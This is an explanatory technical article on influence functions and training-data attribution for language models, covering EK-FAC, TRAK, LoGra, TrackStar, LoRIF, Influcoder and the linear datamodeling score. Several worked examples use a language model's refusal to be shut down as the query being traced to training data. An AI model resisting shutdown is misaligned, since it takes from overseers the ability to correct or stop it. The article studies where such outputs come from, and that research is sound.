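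6. For each query, arrange the layer's part of the gradient as a P × M matrix V and compute Q_S [(Q_Sᵀ V Q_A) ÷ (Λ + λ)] Q_Aᵀ, dividing entry by entry.

The last step rotates the gradient into the new directions, divides by the curvature in each, and rotates back. Steps 1 to 4 take a lot of compute but run only once per model. After that, each new query requires one gradient and a few matrix multiplications.

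EK-FAC stores Q_A, Q_S and Λ, which have M², P² and MP entries, so it needs M/P + P/M + 1 times as much memory as the layer's MP weights. For the 4,096 by 16,384 layer, this is 0.25 + 4 + 1 = 5.25 times. To fit the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues also split each A and S into two diagonal blocks and ignored everything outside them, which halves the memory these matrices need. On the 810-million-parameter model, splitting the matrices only slightly reduced the correlation with full EK-FAC.

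### What the assumptions lose

K-FAC and EK-FAC treat layers as independent, so they set all the curvature between weights in different layers to zero. If two layers can change the output in the same way, a real update would split the change between them, which the approximation cannot represent. One benefit of the assumption is that an influence score becomes a sum of one score per layer, which allowed Grosse and colleagues to divide influence among layers.

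Within a layer, K-FAC assumes that activations are independent of pseudo-gradients. Suppose that for one weight, the squared activation a² and the squared pseudo-gradient d² are each 0 half of the time and 2 the other half. K-FAC estimates the curvature as 1 × 1 = 1 regardless of how the two are related. The true average of a²d² is 2 if they are always large together and 0 if they never are. EK-FAC's fourth step would correct this example by measuring the product directly. But EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions, so if the layer's true eigenvectors are not pairs of the kind that K-FAC uses, it still omits the interactions between K-FAC's directions.

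For text, the gradient for a sequence is a sum over its tokens, so it is no longer a single product a ⊗ d. If the T tokens in a sequence contributed independently, the curvature would be T times that of one token. If they all contributed identically, it would be T² times, which is 512 times larger for a sequence of 512 tokens. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the correlation between tokens depends on the direction. Gradients along directions related to grammar may be nearly independent from token to token, while those along directions related to a document's topic may be strongly correlated. They fit A and S as if tokens were independent, then use the exact summed pseudo-gradients to measure Λ. This gets the curvature along each chosen direction right on average but can still miss correlations between directions.

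Grosse and colleagues' 2023 work also leaves out part of the network. In each transformer layer, they computed influence only through the weights of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. They held fixed the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, as well as the embeddings and normalisation. They did so for simplicity, reasoning that MLPs hold most of the parameters and that earlier work had located factual knowledge there. A training text that mostly taught the model where to attend could therefore score too low.

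These approximations are in addition to the linearisation in G itself. Grosse and colleagues note that this linearisation cannot represent learning that requires several weight matrices to change together nonlinearly.

### How much damping changes the answer

Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to 0.1 times the mean of that layer's measured eigenvalues. This mostly affects directions of low curvature.

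Take the eigenvalues 10 and 0.01 again. Their mean is 5.005, so λ is about 0.5. The inverse weights change from 0.1 and 100 to 1/10.5 and 1/0.51:

| Eigenvalue | Inverse weight without damping | Inverse weight with damping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.96 |

Damping hardly changes the steep direction's weight but cuts the flat direction's by 98%, so the flat direction goes from having 1,000 times the steep one's weight to having about 21 times. The plain gradient dot product, which ignores curvature, gives the two directions equal weight. The damped estimate is therefore much closer to that dot product than the undamped estimate is, at least when a few large eigenvalues dominate the mean.

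Some damping is unavoidable because estimates of near-zero curvature are mostly noise and their inverses can be enormous. But the damping term λ is also part of the PBRF's definition, so two groups that use different values of λ are not estimating quite the same quantity.

### Checking EK-FAC against the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues tested the approximation by computing the PBRF directly, optimising the reweighted objective for one training example at a time. They first did this for small networks, where the optimisation can run to convergence. They used MLPs with two hidden layers for Concrete and Energy (both regression datasets), MNIST and FashionMNIST, and they used a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. For each network, they estimated the influence of 500 random training points on a test point's loss and measured the Pearson correlation between these estimates and the PBRF. They then averaged the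 correlations over ten random test points.

On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated better with the PBRF than the plain dot product of the two gradients did, and EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster over the ten measurements, even including the time to fit it, because LiSSA has to solve a new problem for each measurement.

They then repeated the test on the 810-million-parameter language model with five queries, including the shutdown refusal. The three methods ranked in the same order. The reference values are less certain here because they computed the PBRF with a large number of optimisation steps rather than from a converged solution. They did not run this check on the three larger models, so the evidence for the 52-billion-parameter model depends on the method scaling well.

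A search of 100,000 sequences gives some idea of the practical difference between EK-FAC and the dot product. For the shutdown query on the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequence by EK-FAC was a talk about Spartan warriors that shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the refusal. The top sequence by dot product was a transcript of someone giving instructions for a craft project. Neither explains much about why a model would refuse to be shut down, but the first has a visible connection to the refusal.

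The comparison is somewhat unfair to the dot product. The rate of change of the PBRF contains (G + λI)⁻¹ by definition, so a method that omits G starts at a disadvantage. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the dot product also has its own justification, from the 2020 method TracIn. A training step on an example moves the parameters slightly down that example's gradient, which changes the query's loss by roughly the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. Summing these changes over every step that used the example gives its contribution to training. Using only the final checkpoint and assuming a constant step size reduces this sum to the dot product with no curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore include a normalised dot product in their own comparison, and say there are reasons to think it is a better choice than it looks.

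### What better curvature buys

A closer approximation of G does not necessarily predict the effect of retraining better, because the formula has other sources of error. Two studies from 2025 tested this using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values of the measurement across new models trained on many random subsets of the training data. The predicted value for each model is the sum of the influence scores of the examples in its subset.

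In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They trained MLPs on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and retrained 5,000 models per setting, using 50 random seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data. They then degraded the Hessian in four steps: replacing it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, dropping the curvature between layers, applying EK-FAC, and finally applying K-FAC.

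The LDS generally fell in that order, although it was similar for the exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton Hessian. To measure the error in the curvature itself, Hong and colleagues applied each approximate inverse to a training gradient, multiplied the result by the true Hessian, and checked how far the product was from the original gradient. The table shows each of the four steps' share of the total error and of the total drop in LDS for an eight-layer network.

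| Step | Share of error after 10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS drop after 10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% / 3% / 0% | 72% / 19% / 5% |
| Dropping curvature between layers | 7% / 13% / 8% | 13% / 26% / 47% |
| To EK-FAC | 30% / 27% / 51% | −2% / 30% / 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% / 58% / 41% | 18% / 24% / 39% |

The error and LDS halves of the table show different patterns. The last step, which discards the corrected eigenvalues, adds the most error in the first two cases, but it accounts for at most 46% of the drop in LDS in the settings Hong and colleagues tabulate. Their abstract nevertheless attributes the majority of both the error and the LDS drop to this step. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton version adds almost no error but causes most of the drop in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, when the differences between methods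 are smaller, treating layers as independent causes the largest drop in LDS.

The eigenvalue correction therefore seems worth having, but it leaves much of the error uncorrected. The problem is worse in deeper networks, where the curvature between layers was larger and the true eigenvectors were further from K-FAC's. Language models have dozens of layers, which suggests that EK-FAC could be less accurate for them. However, Hong and colleagues cite a theoretical result that curvature between layers becomes relatively small as the number of possible outputs grows, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. That result covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation, and the experiments included no transformers, so it is still unclear whether EK-FAC is less accurate for language models.

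Wang and colleagues tested a way to reduce the error without giving up EK-FAC's speed. Their method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC's answer as a first guess and then improves it with LiSSA-style steps. If Ĝ is the EK-FAC approximation and x is the current answer, each step is

x ← x − α(Ĝ + λI)⁻¹ [(G̃ + λI)x − ∇f].

The expression in square brackets is zero when x is exact, so it measures the remaining error. Multiplying it by EK-FAC's inverse reduces the error at a similar rate in steep and flat directions. Suppose the true curvature in a flat direction is 0.01, EK-FAC's estimate is 0.0125, and there is no damping. The correct multiplier is 100. EK-FAC alone gives 80, and with α = 1 the next two steps give 96 and 99.2. In the earlier example, LiSSA took 3,000 steps to reach 95. Real batches are noisy and need a smaller α, but ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps.

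Wang and colleagues compared the methods on small regression and image datasets and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The GPT-2 test required fine-tuning 1,000 models. ASTRA's LDS was higher than EK-FAC's in almost every setting and was around 0.5 in many. Averaging scores over models trained from different random seeds often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging.

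These gains may be smaller for large language models. EK-FAC needs two extra assumptions for convolutional layers like those in the ResNet, and standard language models have no such layers. Averaging over seeds requires several trained models, which for pretraining would mean several full runs. ASTRA adds a few hundred steps per query. This is modest compared with computing gradients for a whole training corpus, but it brings back some of the per-query work that EK-FAC had removed.

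Wang and colleagues restricted the inverse-Hessian-vector product to directions with eigenvalues above various thresholds, using networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST with very light damping (λ = 0.0001). The LDS fell substantially when they kept only the high-eigenvalue directions, and it kept rising as the solver resolved the low-eigenvalue ones. Damping at 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue suppresses those low-eigenvalue directions, so if language models behave the same way, the 2023 estimates may have given up some accuracy for stability.

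### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the inverse altogether. It replaces the single set of trained parameters with a probability distribution over nearby parameters, where those with lower training loss are more likely. An example's influence is then how much the average of the measurement f over this distribution changes when that example gets more weight.

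If βᵢ is the weight on example i and ℓᵢ is its loss, the probability of a set of parameters is proportional to exp(−Σβᵢℓᵢ), times a factor that keeps the parameters close to the trained ones. Differentiating the average of f with respect to βᵢ gives

dE[f]/dβᵢ = −(E[f ℓᵢ] − E[f] E[ℓᵢ]) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, f).

The influence is therefore minus the covariance between the example's loss and the measurement. Suppose that, as the parameters vary around their trained values, the refusal becomes more likely whenever the loss on a certain story falls. The covariance is then negative, so the story has a positive influence on the refusal.

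The shape of the distribution still incorporates the inverse curvature. If the training loss is quadratic with curvature c, the parameters have variance 1/c, so curvatures of 10 and 0.01 give variances of 0.1 and 100. The factor that keeps the parameters near their trained values adds a constant γ to the curvature, which acts like damping. Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of their estimate is the damped influence function, while the full covariance also reflects how the loss departs from a quadratic.

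The method samples from the distribution using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step resembles an ordinary training step with added random noise and a pull back towards the trained parameters. At each sampled set of parameters, the method records the model's loss on every candidate training example and query, then computes covariances from these losses. This works for any differentiable network, including attention layers, and gives the influence of every training token on every query token without extra model runs. On Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, the most strongly linked tokens included translations ("She" and "elle") and different ways of writing a number ("3" and "three").

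Kreer and colleagues report that the method matches the best classical approximations at predicting the results of retraining. It needs no fitting in advance, which makes it attractive for a few queries and a small set of candidates. But the model has to process every candidate once per sample, so searching ten million sequences with 1,000 samples would take ten billion runs. Kreer and colleagues consider EK-FAC more efficient for large searches with many queries.

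EK-FAC's assumptions introduce a bias that more data will not remove, whereas more samples should in principle bring the Bayesian estimate closer to its target. In practice, the sampler may never explore the distribution properly, because the usual convergence guarantees may not hold for neural networks. The target also depends on γ and on a temperature that controls how strongly the distribution favours low loss. Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous way yet to choose either.

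## Scoring a training corpus

EK-FAC makes the inverse-Hessian-vector product fast to compute, but the influence formula also requires the gradient of the loss on every candidate document. Each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, which is most of the computation in a training step. Scanning the whole pretraining corpus therefore takes about as much computation as pretraining, and Grosse and colleagues point out that a naive implementation would repeat the scan for every query.

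Storing the gradients at full size is impractical. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) note in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that one gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes in half precision. At that rate, the gradients for the 365 million documents of C4, a public web corpus, would fill 5.8 million terabytes. Grosse and colleagues note that reading such gradients from disk is also slower than recomputing them. The available shortcuts all change either the scores or which documents are scored.

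### Searching fewer documents

The simplest shortcut is to discard most of the corpus before computing any gradients. Grosse and colleagues did this with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In their version, each query token that appears in a document adds

log((C + 1)/(n + 0.5))

to the document's score, where C is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the token. In a corpus of 10 million documents, a token found in 1,000 of them adds 9.2, while a token found in half of them adds only 0.7. Grosse and colleagues then computed influence for the 10,000 sequences with the highest TF-IDF scores.

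Filtering by word overlap assumes that influential documents share words with the query. A story about a soldier begging for his life could influence the shutdown refusal without containing any of its rarer words, and the filter would remove it. Filtering also makes queries hard to compare, because a difference in their influential documents could come from the model or just from the word matching.

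Grosse and colleagues therefore also scanned unfiltered text. They fitted a power law to the highest influence scores in a sample of 5 million sequences, then used it to estimate how much unfiltered text they would need to scan to find ten sequences as influential as the top ten from TF-IDF. The estimate was about 5 million sequences for most queries, so they scanned at least 10 million. That is about 5 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 7.1 trillion in the first phase of Instella-MoE's pretraining. A sample of that size can show what kinds of text are influential, but if a behaviour depends on a few hundred documents in a corpus that large, the sample will probably miss all of them.

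### Sharing each gradient among many queries

A document's gradient does not depend on the query, so one can compute it once, take its dot product with the preconditioned gradient of every query (the query's gradient multiplied by the inverse curvature), and then discard it. Grosse and colleagues call this query batching. But all the preconditioned query gradients have to stay in memory during the scan, and each is as large as the part of the model under study.

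For one layer, a query gradient is a matrix of the same shape as the weights. Before preconditioning, it is a sum of products of two vectors, one product per token, so its rank is at most the number of tokens in the query. Preconditioning removes that guarantee, but Grosse and colleagues found on the 52-billion-parameter model that approximating each matrix with only 32 such products caused negligible error in the influence scores. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this means storing about 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million, so hundreds of queries fit in memory at once.

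Query batching adds very little error, but it still needs one gradient per document, and researchers have to choose the queries before the scan begins. If the results suggest a new query, they have to scan the corpus again.

### Storing projected gradients

Projection methods compress each document's gradient and store it for later queries. They multiply the gradient, which has one entry per parameter, by a random matrix P with only k rows. The result has k entries, and dot products between projected gradients are roughly the same as between the originals. Choe and colleagues write the projected influence score as

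(P g_q)ᵀ (P H Pᵀ)⁻¹ (P g_z),

where g_q is the gradient of the loss on the query, g_z is the gradient of the loss on the document, and H is the curvature matrix. There is no minus sign because g_q is the gradient of a loss rather than a log-probability. The matrix in the middle has only k × k entries, so inverting it directly is feasible for moderate k.

Random projection adds noise to the scores. Two gradients at right angles have a cosine of 0, but after projection to k dimensions their cosine is typically about 1/√k away from 0, which is 0.016 for k = 4,096 and 0.004 for k = 65,536. The problem is worse in a larger corpus, because more unrelated documents can score well by chance.

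#### TRAK

*TRAK* (2023) describes an early method of this kind, which uses one or more trained models to compute a gradient for each example, projects the gradients with a random matrix, and combines the results into a score. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) explains that TRAK estimates the curvature from the projected gradients. TRAK also differentiates a margin between the correct answer and the alternatives, rather than the loss.

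The projection matrix can itself be too large to store. For a model with 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, it would take more than a terabyte, so TRAK's software generates it in blocks from pseudo-random numbers and never stores the whole matrix. Choe and colleagues estimate that it would take 128 terabytes for 8 billion parameters and k of about 4,000. When they tried TRAK on models with more than a billion parameters, it ran out of memory on a GPU with 80 gigabytes.

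A small projection dimension k saves space but can spoil the ranking. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves this for a statistical model with d parameters. Projection shrinks a training point's influence on itself by a factor of order k/d, but the upper bound on its influence on an unrelated point shrinks only with √(k/d). If k is a hundredth of d, the point's influence on itself falls about a hundredfold, while its spurious influence on an unrelated point may fall only tenfold, so the two can become similar in size. To rule this out, k has to be much larger than d/‖β*‖², where β* is the model's true parameter vector. The threshold for a language model is unclear, since its gradients may vary mostly along far fewer directions than it has parameters.

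#### LoGra

Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, avoids the huge projection matrix by using the structure of a layer's gradient. That gradient is the sum over tokens of aₜ ⊗ dₜ, where aₜ is the layer's input at token t and dₜ is the gradient at its output. LoGra projects the two vectors separately and then multiplies them:

Σₜ (P_in aₜ) ⊗ (P_out dₜ)

The result is the same as projecting the full gradient with the matrix P_in ⊗ P_out, but the full gradient never has to be stored in memory. For the 4,096 by 16,384 layer, projecting to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers takes two small matrices with 1.3 million entries between them, whereas a single unstructured matrix would have 275 billion. LoGra implements the projection by adding to each layer a small side branch whose middle matrix is all zeros. The branch leaves the model's output unchanged, and the gradient of the middle matrix is exactly the projected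 gradient.

Choe and colleagues ran LoGra on Llama 3 8B with a random 1-billion-token subset of a web corpus. The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. At the reported speed of 4,696 tokens per second, computing them would take about 59 hours on one A100 GPU. LoGra then scored 79,004 document-query pairs per second, compared with 12.2 for EK-FAC. For 256 queries, they estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU hours. At its measured speed, LoGra would need less than two GPU hours once the gradients are stored.

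The comparison understates EK-FAC's efficiency because the test ran it on only four queries at a time. With rank-32 query batching, it could use each document gradient for all 256 queries. If all the queries are known in advance, both methods can therefore compute just one gradient per document. LoGra's main advantage is then that it can handle the next set of queries without computing new document gradients. This requires storage, which would reach about 25,000 terabytes for 7.1 trillion tokens at the same rate.

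Choe and colleagues justify the loss of information by comparing projection to damping, which already gives flat (low-curvature) directions less weight. Projecting onto only the steepest directions would remove the flat ones altogether. But Wang and colleagues found in experiments on small networks that flat directions carried useful information. For their large models, Choe and colleagues used random projections, which do not favour steep directions, because projecting onto the steepest directions had done relatively poorly on GPT-2. They suspect this was because their version of K-FAC was a poor fit for transformers.

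#### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues combined several earlier corrections in a method called TrackStar. It processes each document and query as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for all parameters except the token embeddings, summed over the tokens. For a query, only the completion's tokens count.
2. Divide each entry by the square root of that parameter's average squared gradient, which the training optimiser already tracks. This stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating.
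3. Project the result to 65,536 numbers, using separate projections for the two sides of each weight matrix as LoGra does.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a curvature matrix estimated from projected gradients. Because this happens to both the document and the query, their dot product contains R⁻¹.
5. Divide the vector by its length.

The influence score is the dot product of the two final vectors.

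R is a weighted average of two matrices, one computed from training documents and one from the queries, with a weight of 0.90 or 0.99 on the query matrix. Chang and colleagues studied factual prompts that followed templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". Without the query matrix, documents that merely resembled the template often ranked highly. Adding this matrix shrinks roughly the 1,000 strongest gradient components that the queries share. It also makes a document's score for one query depend on the other queries in the set.

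Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to score all 365 million C4 documents, about 160 billion tokens, for an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on the same corpus. The index took 87 terabytes. Building it requires a gradient for every document, so the initial computation is still comparable to one pass of training. Results for this model were still improving at 65,536 dimensions, the most that memory allowed.

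### Documents with large gradients

The last step of TrackStar changes the meaning of the score. After the curvature correction, a raw influence score is the length of the document's gradient times the length of the query's gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. The length of the query's gradient is the same for every document, but the length of the document's gradient can vary widely. It is often large when the document is long, because the gradient is a sum over tokens, or when the model predicts the document badly.

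Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. Document A has a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.05 with the query, while document B has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.4. The raw scores are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so A ranks first even though many unrelated documents might have a similar cosine with the query. Choe and colleagues found that raw influence functions often put documents with unusually large gradients at the top.

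An earlier method, ℓ-RelatIF, corrects for a document's influence on itself, g_zᵀ H⁻¹ g_z, by dividing the document's score by the square root of that self-influence. TrackStar makes the same correction after multiplying each gradient by R^(−1/2). The resulting vector has length √(gᵀ R⁻¹ g), which is the square root of the self-influence in these coordinates, and TrackStar divides the vector by that length.

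The raw score estimates how much one added copy of the document would change the query's loss. According to Chang and colleagues, the normalised score is instead highest for documents that change the query's loss most for a fixed change in the overall loss. In the example, B now ranks first, although a copy of A would have the larger estimated effect. Normalisation therefore helps find documents specific to the query, but a normalised score does not measure how much the query's probability would change, and summing normalised scores does not estimate the effect of removing a group of documents.

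Chang and colleagues tested the change by training the final model for one more step on each of a query's ten top-ranked C4 documents and measuring the probability of the completion. The probability rose by an average of 0.04% for documents ranked by dot product and 1.95% for those ranked by cosine, without R in either case. They found this somewhat surprising, because normalisation penalises documents with large overall effects, and some of those might be expected to affect the query strongly too. They attribute the result to normalisation removing noise from the ranking.

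Repetitive text remains a problem after normalisation. For a query completed with "English", one of TrackStar's top three results was a page that repeated a notice about which languages an entry was available in. Repeating a sentence adds similar gradients, which lengthens their sum but hardly changes its direction, so the cosine stays high. In a more varied document, the gradients of the other sentences dilute the relevant sentence's gradient.

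### Compressing the index further

A stored index can still be slow to search. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found that loading the stored gradients took 96% of LoGra's query time in a test on GPT-2. Their method, LoRIF, adds two approximations to LoGra.

The first approximation compresses the gradients again. LoGra stores a small matrix for each layer and document, and LoRIF replaces it with one product of two vectors, or a few such products. For a 64 by 64 matrix, using one pair of vectors reduces the number of stored entries from 4,096 to 128. The second approximation simplifies the curvature. LoRIF keeps the r strongest directions in the stored gradients and divides by σ² + λ in a kept direction with curvature σ². In all other directions it divides by λ alone, as if the training loss were flat there.

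Li and colleagues measured how much each approximation lowers the LDS on GPT-2. The reduction factor in the table is how much the projection shrinks each side of a layer's gradient matrix, so a smaller factor preserves more detail.

| Reduction factor | Stored gradient | Curvature | Storage (GiB) | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Full matrix | Full | 143.7 | 0.214 |
| 16 | Full matrix | Strongest directions | 143.7 | 0.208 |
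| 16 | One pair of vectors | Strongest directions | 4.1 | 0.139 |
| 4 | Full matrix | Strongest directions | 2,297.7 | 0.353 |
| 4 | One pair of vectors | Strongest directions | 16.6 | 0.207 |

Approximating the curvature lowers the LDS only slightly, but compressing each gradient to one pair of vectors lowers it by 33% to 41%. LoRIF makes up for this by starting from a more detailed projection. The last row has nearly the same LDS as the first and uses about a ninth of the storage.

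The loss may be smaller for some larger models. One pair of vectors captured 30% to 39% of the squared size of the projected gradients in GPT-2 and OLMo-3-7B, but 55% to 74% in Apertus-70B. Li and colleagues caution that model size alone may not explain the difference.

An index of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B, each cut to 512 tokens, took up 334 or 1,335 GiB depending on the settings, and scoring 1,000 queries took about 4 or 14 minutes. Building the index took 186 or 200 hours on two H200 GPUs, nearly all of it spent computing gradients. LoRIF does not remove this initial computation. For OLMo-3-7B, a pass over 2.2 million examples of up to 1,024 tokens took about 68 hours on one H200. At that rate, 7.1 trillion tokens would take one GPU at least 24 years.

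### Predicting influence from text

In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) train a small text encoder to predict influence rankings, so that they don't have to compute a gradient for every document. They first compute gradients for a sample of documents and queries, using only the parameters of LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a model to reduce the compute needed for fine-tuning. They then train the encoder so that the cosine similarity between its representations of a document and a query tracks the cosine similarity between their gradients. Once the encoder is trained, each new document needs only one pass through it.

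Influcoder, an encoder with 68 million parameters, processed documents 35 times faster than LoGra when the target model was Qwen3-4B. Kachler and colleagues also compared Influcoder with LESS, an earlier method that computes LoRA gradients for every document, on the task of finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations. They measured each ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. On two versions of the task, Influcoder scored 0.646 and 0.714, while LESS scored 0.659 and 0.758. Without influence training, Influcoder's encoder scored 0.544 and 0.554. On the first version, Influcoder took 126 seconds plus 247 seconds for setup, and LESS took 4,801 seconds.

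In a search for training examples that state a given fact, Influcoder's recall within the top 50 results was 0.460, against 0.499 for LESS. The gradient cosines that Influcoder's encoder imitates leave out the inverse Hessian, and any errors in them are in addition to this gap.

The encoder's performance also drops significantly on kinds of data absent from its training sample. This limits its use for explaining unexpected behaviour, because the influential documents may be of a kind nobody thought to include. TF-IDF has a similar weakness, although an encoder can recognise related texts that share no words.

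### Splitting a score among layers and tokens

All these methods give a document one score, but a reader of a 512-token sequence may want to know which part of it mattered. EK-FAC already gives a separate score for each layer. Because a document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, Grosse and colleagues can split the influence by token as well:

Σ_ℓ Σₜ q_ℓᵀ (G_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ r_ℓ,ₜ.

Here q_ℓ is the negative gradient of the query measurement in layer ℓ, G_ℓ is that layer's approximate curvature, and r_ℓ,ₜ is the part of the document's loss gradient that arises at token t. Each term belongs to one layer and one token, so summing over tokens gives a layer's share of the score, and summing over layers gives a token's share. TrackStar sums over tokens before it stores a gradient, so finding which tokens contributed would require recomputing the gradients of its top documents.

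Token shares are easy to misread because a language model predicts each token at the position before it, and the corresponding parameter update occurs there too. For example, one influential sequence for the query about the first US President contains the phrase "President George Washington". If the sequence is influential because the model learns to predict "George" in that phrase, the highlighted token is "President".

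A token's share also doesn't measure the effect of deleting that token. The update at each position depends on activations carrying information from earlier tokens and on gradients from later predictions. If the model's attention gathers information about a sentence at its final full stop, the full stop could have a large share even though replacing it with a comma would change little. Grosse and colleagues also found it hard to learn much from the sign of an individual token's share.

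They tried directly estimating how the parameters would change if one token were erased. In training, a token serves both as a prediction target and as context for later predictions. To erase it as a target, they removed its term from the loss. To erase it as context, they set its embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, to zero, though they did not find this formulation satisfying. They mainly used the simpler split in their visualisations.

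Grosse and colleagues also used token shares to check the rankings, because sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens often appeared irrelevant to the query. They measured this concentration by dividing the square root of the sum of the squared shares by the sum of their absolute values. The ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally, and 0.58 if three do. They marked sequences with a ratio above 2/3 as spurious and usually left them out of the examples they showed, but could not say whether such sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence.

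## How well the estimates predict retraining

When an odd-looking training sequence ranks at the top for a query, either the ranking is wrong or the sequence influenced the model in an unexpected way. Finding out which requires an experiment. Researchers have tested influence estimates in many experiments, but they have compared them with three different things.

Some experiments compare influence estimates with the PBRF, the local quantity that the damped formula targets, to test the approximations to the curvature and its inverse. Others remove data, retrain the model, and compare the actual change with the predicted one, which tests the counterfactual that most users care about. Still others check whether the top-ranked documents are ones that people already consider relevant, such as sentences that state a queried fact. These relevance tests take less compute because they don't require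 retraining, but they assume that the documents people consider relevant are the ones that shaped the model's behaviour.

Success on one test is little evidence of success on the others. For example, Bae and colleagues' estimates for one MNIST network matched the PBRF almost perfectly but had no clear relation to the results of retraining from scratch. A word-matching search can be excellent at finding sentences that state a fact, but it does not estimate the effect of removing them.

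### The linear datamodeling score

A small example shows how the LDS, the usual measure of agreement with retraining, works. Suppose an influence method gives four training examples the following scores for the shutdown refusal: 0.40 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.05 for C and −0.10 for D. The table compares the summed scores for four subsets with made-up results of retraining on each:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability after retraining | Actual rank |
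|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.65 | 1 | −2.1 | 1 |
| A, C | 0.45 | 2 | −2.6 | 3 |
| B, D | 0.15 | 3 | −2.4 | 2 |
| C, D | −0.05 | 4 | −3.0 | 4 |

The rank correlation for m subsets is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's predicted and actual ranks. Here m is 4 and two subsets are each one place off, so the LDS for this query is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A real test uses far more subsets, often random halves of the training data, and averages the LDS over many queries.

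The LDS depends only on how the subsets are ranked. Multiplying every score by ten would leave it unchanged, so a high LDS is not evidence that a document raised a probability by the amount its score implies. Random halves of a dataset also differ in many examples, so a method could predict their order fairly well and still rank the wrong ten documents highest.

Training noise lowers the LDS too. If a second training run on the same subsets gave −2.4 for {A, C} and −2.6 for {B, D}, the LDS would rise to 1 without any change in the method. Even perfect predictions of the average outcome score below 1 unless one trains several models per subset and averages their outcomes, as Hong and colleagues did.

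### One example in a noisy process

Two training runs on identical data usually produce different models, because the initial parameters and batch order are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution methods should predict the whole distribution of models that a dataset can produce. Removing an example shifts this distribution, and a retrained model is one random draw from the shifted distribution.

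Suppose the log-probability of the refusal varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that removing one story lowers its average by 0.001. With n runs that include the story and n that leave it out, the standard error of the difference is 0.1 × √(2/n). Reducing this to 0.0005, half the size of the effect, requires n = 80,000, or 160,000 runs in total. If a thousand such stories had additive effects, removing them all would lower the log-probability by 1, and one run with them and one without would probably be enough to detect the drop.

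Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Influence estimates may correlate poorly with retraining results because those results are mostly noise. In their experiments on small models, common attribution methods approximated the leave-one-out distribution well. These findings weaken some of the older evidence against influence functions, but they also mean that nobody can check a claim about a single pretraining document in a large model by removing that document and retraining once.

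Removing a training example can change how much predictions vary across retrained models, as well as their average. In a synthetic regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one point whose removal shifted the average prediction the most, and another whose removal shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more across the retrained models. The LDS would miss the second effect because it compares averages. They propose versions of the LDS that compare variances or whole distributions instead.

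### Agreement with a slower solver

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several attribution methods on a tiny transformer with about 1.2 million MLP parameters and 0.4 million attention parameters, trained on Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text. For each of ten test texts, the paper compares each method's ranking of 500 training texts with the ranking from conjugate gradient, an iterative solver that computes the inverse-Hessian-vector product separately for each query.

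| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradient | Preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP layers only | 0.523 | 1.1 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.3 hours |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| Arnoldi iteration (keeps the largest eigenvalues) | 0.071 | 3.4 hours | 235 seconds |
| TRAK | 0.013 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

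Conjugate gradient took 914 seconds per query. Once fitted, EK-FAC was about 250 times faster, and it followed the reference more closely than any other method.

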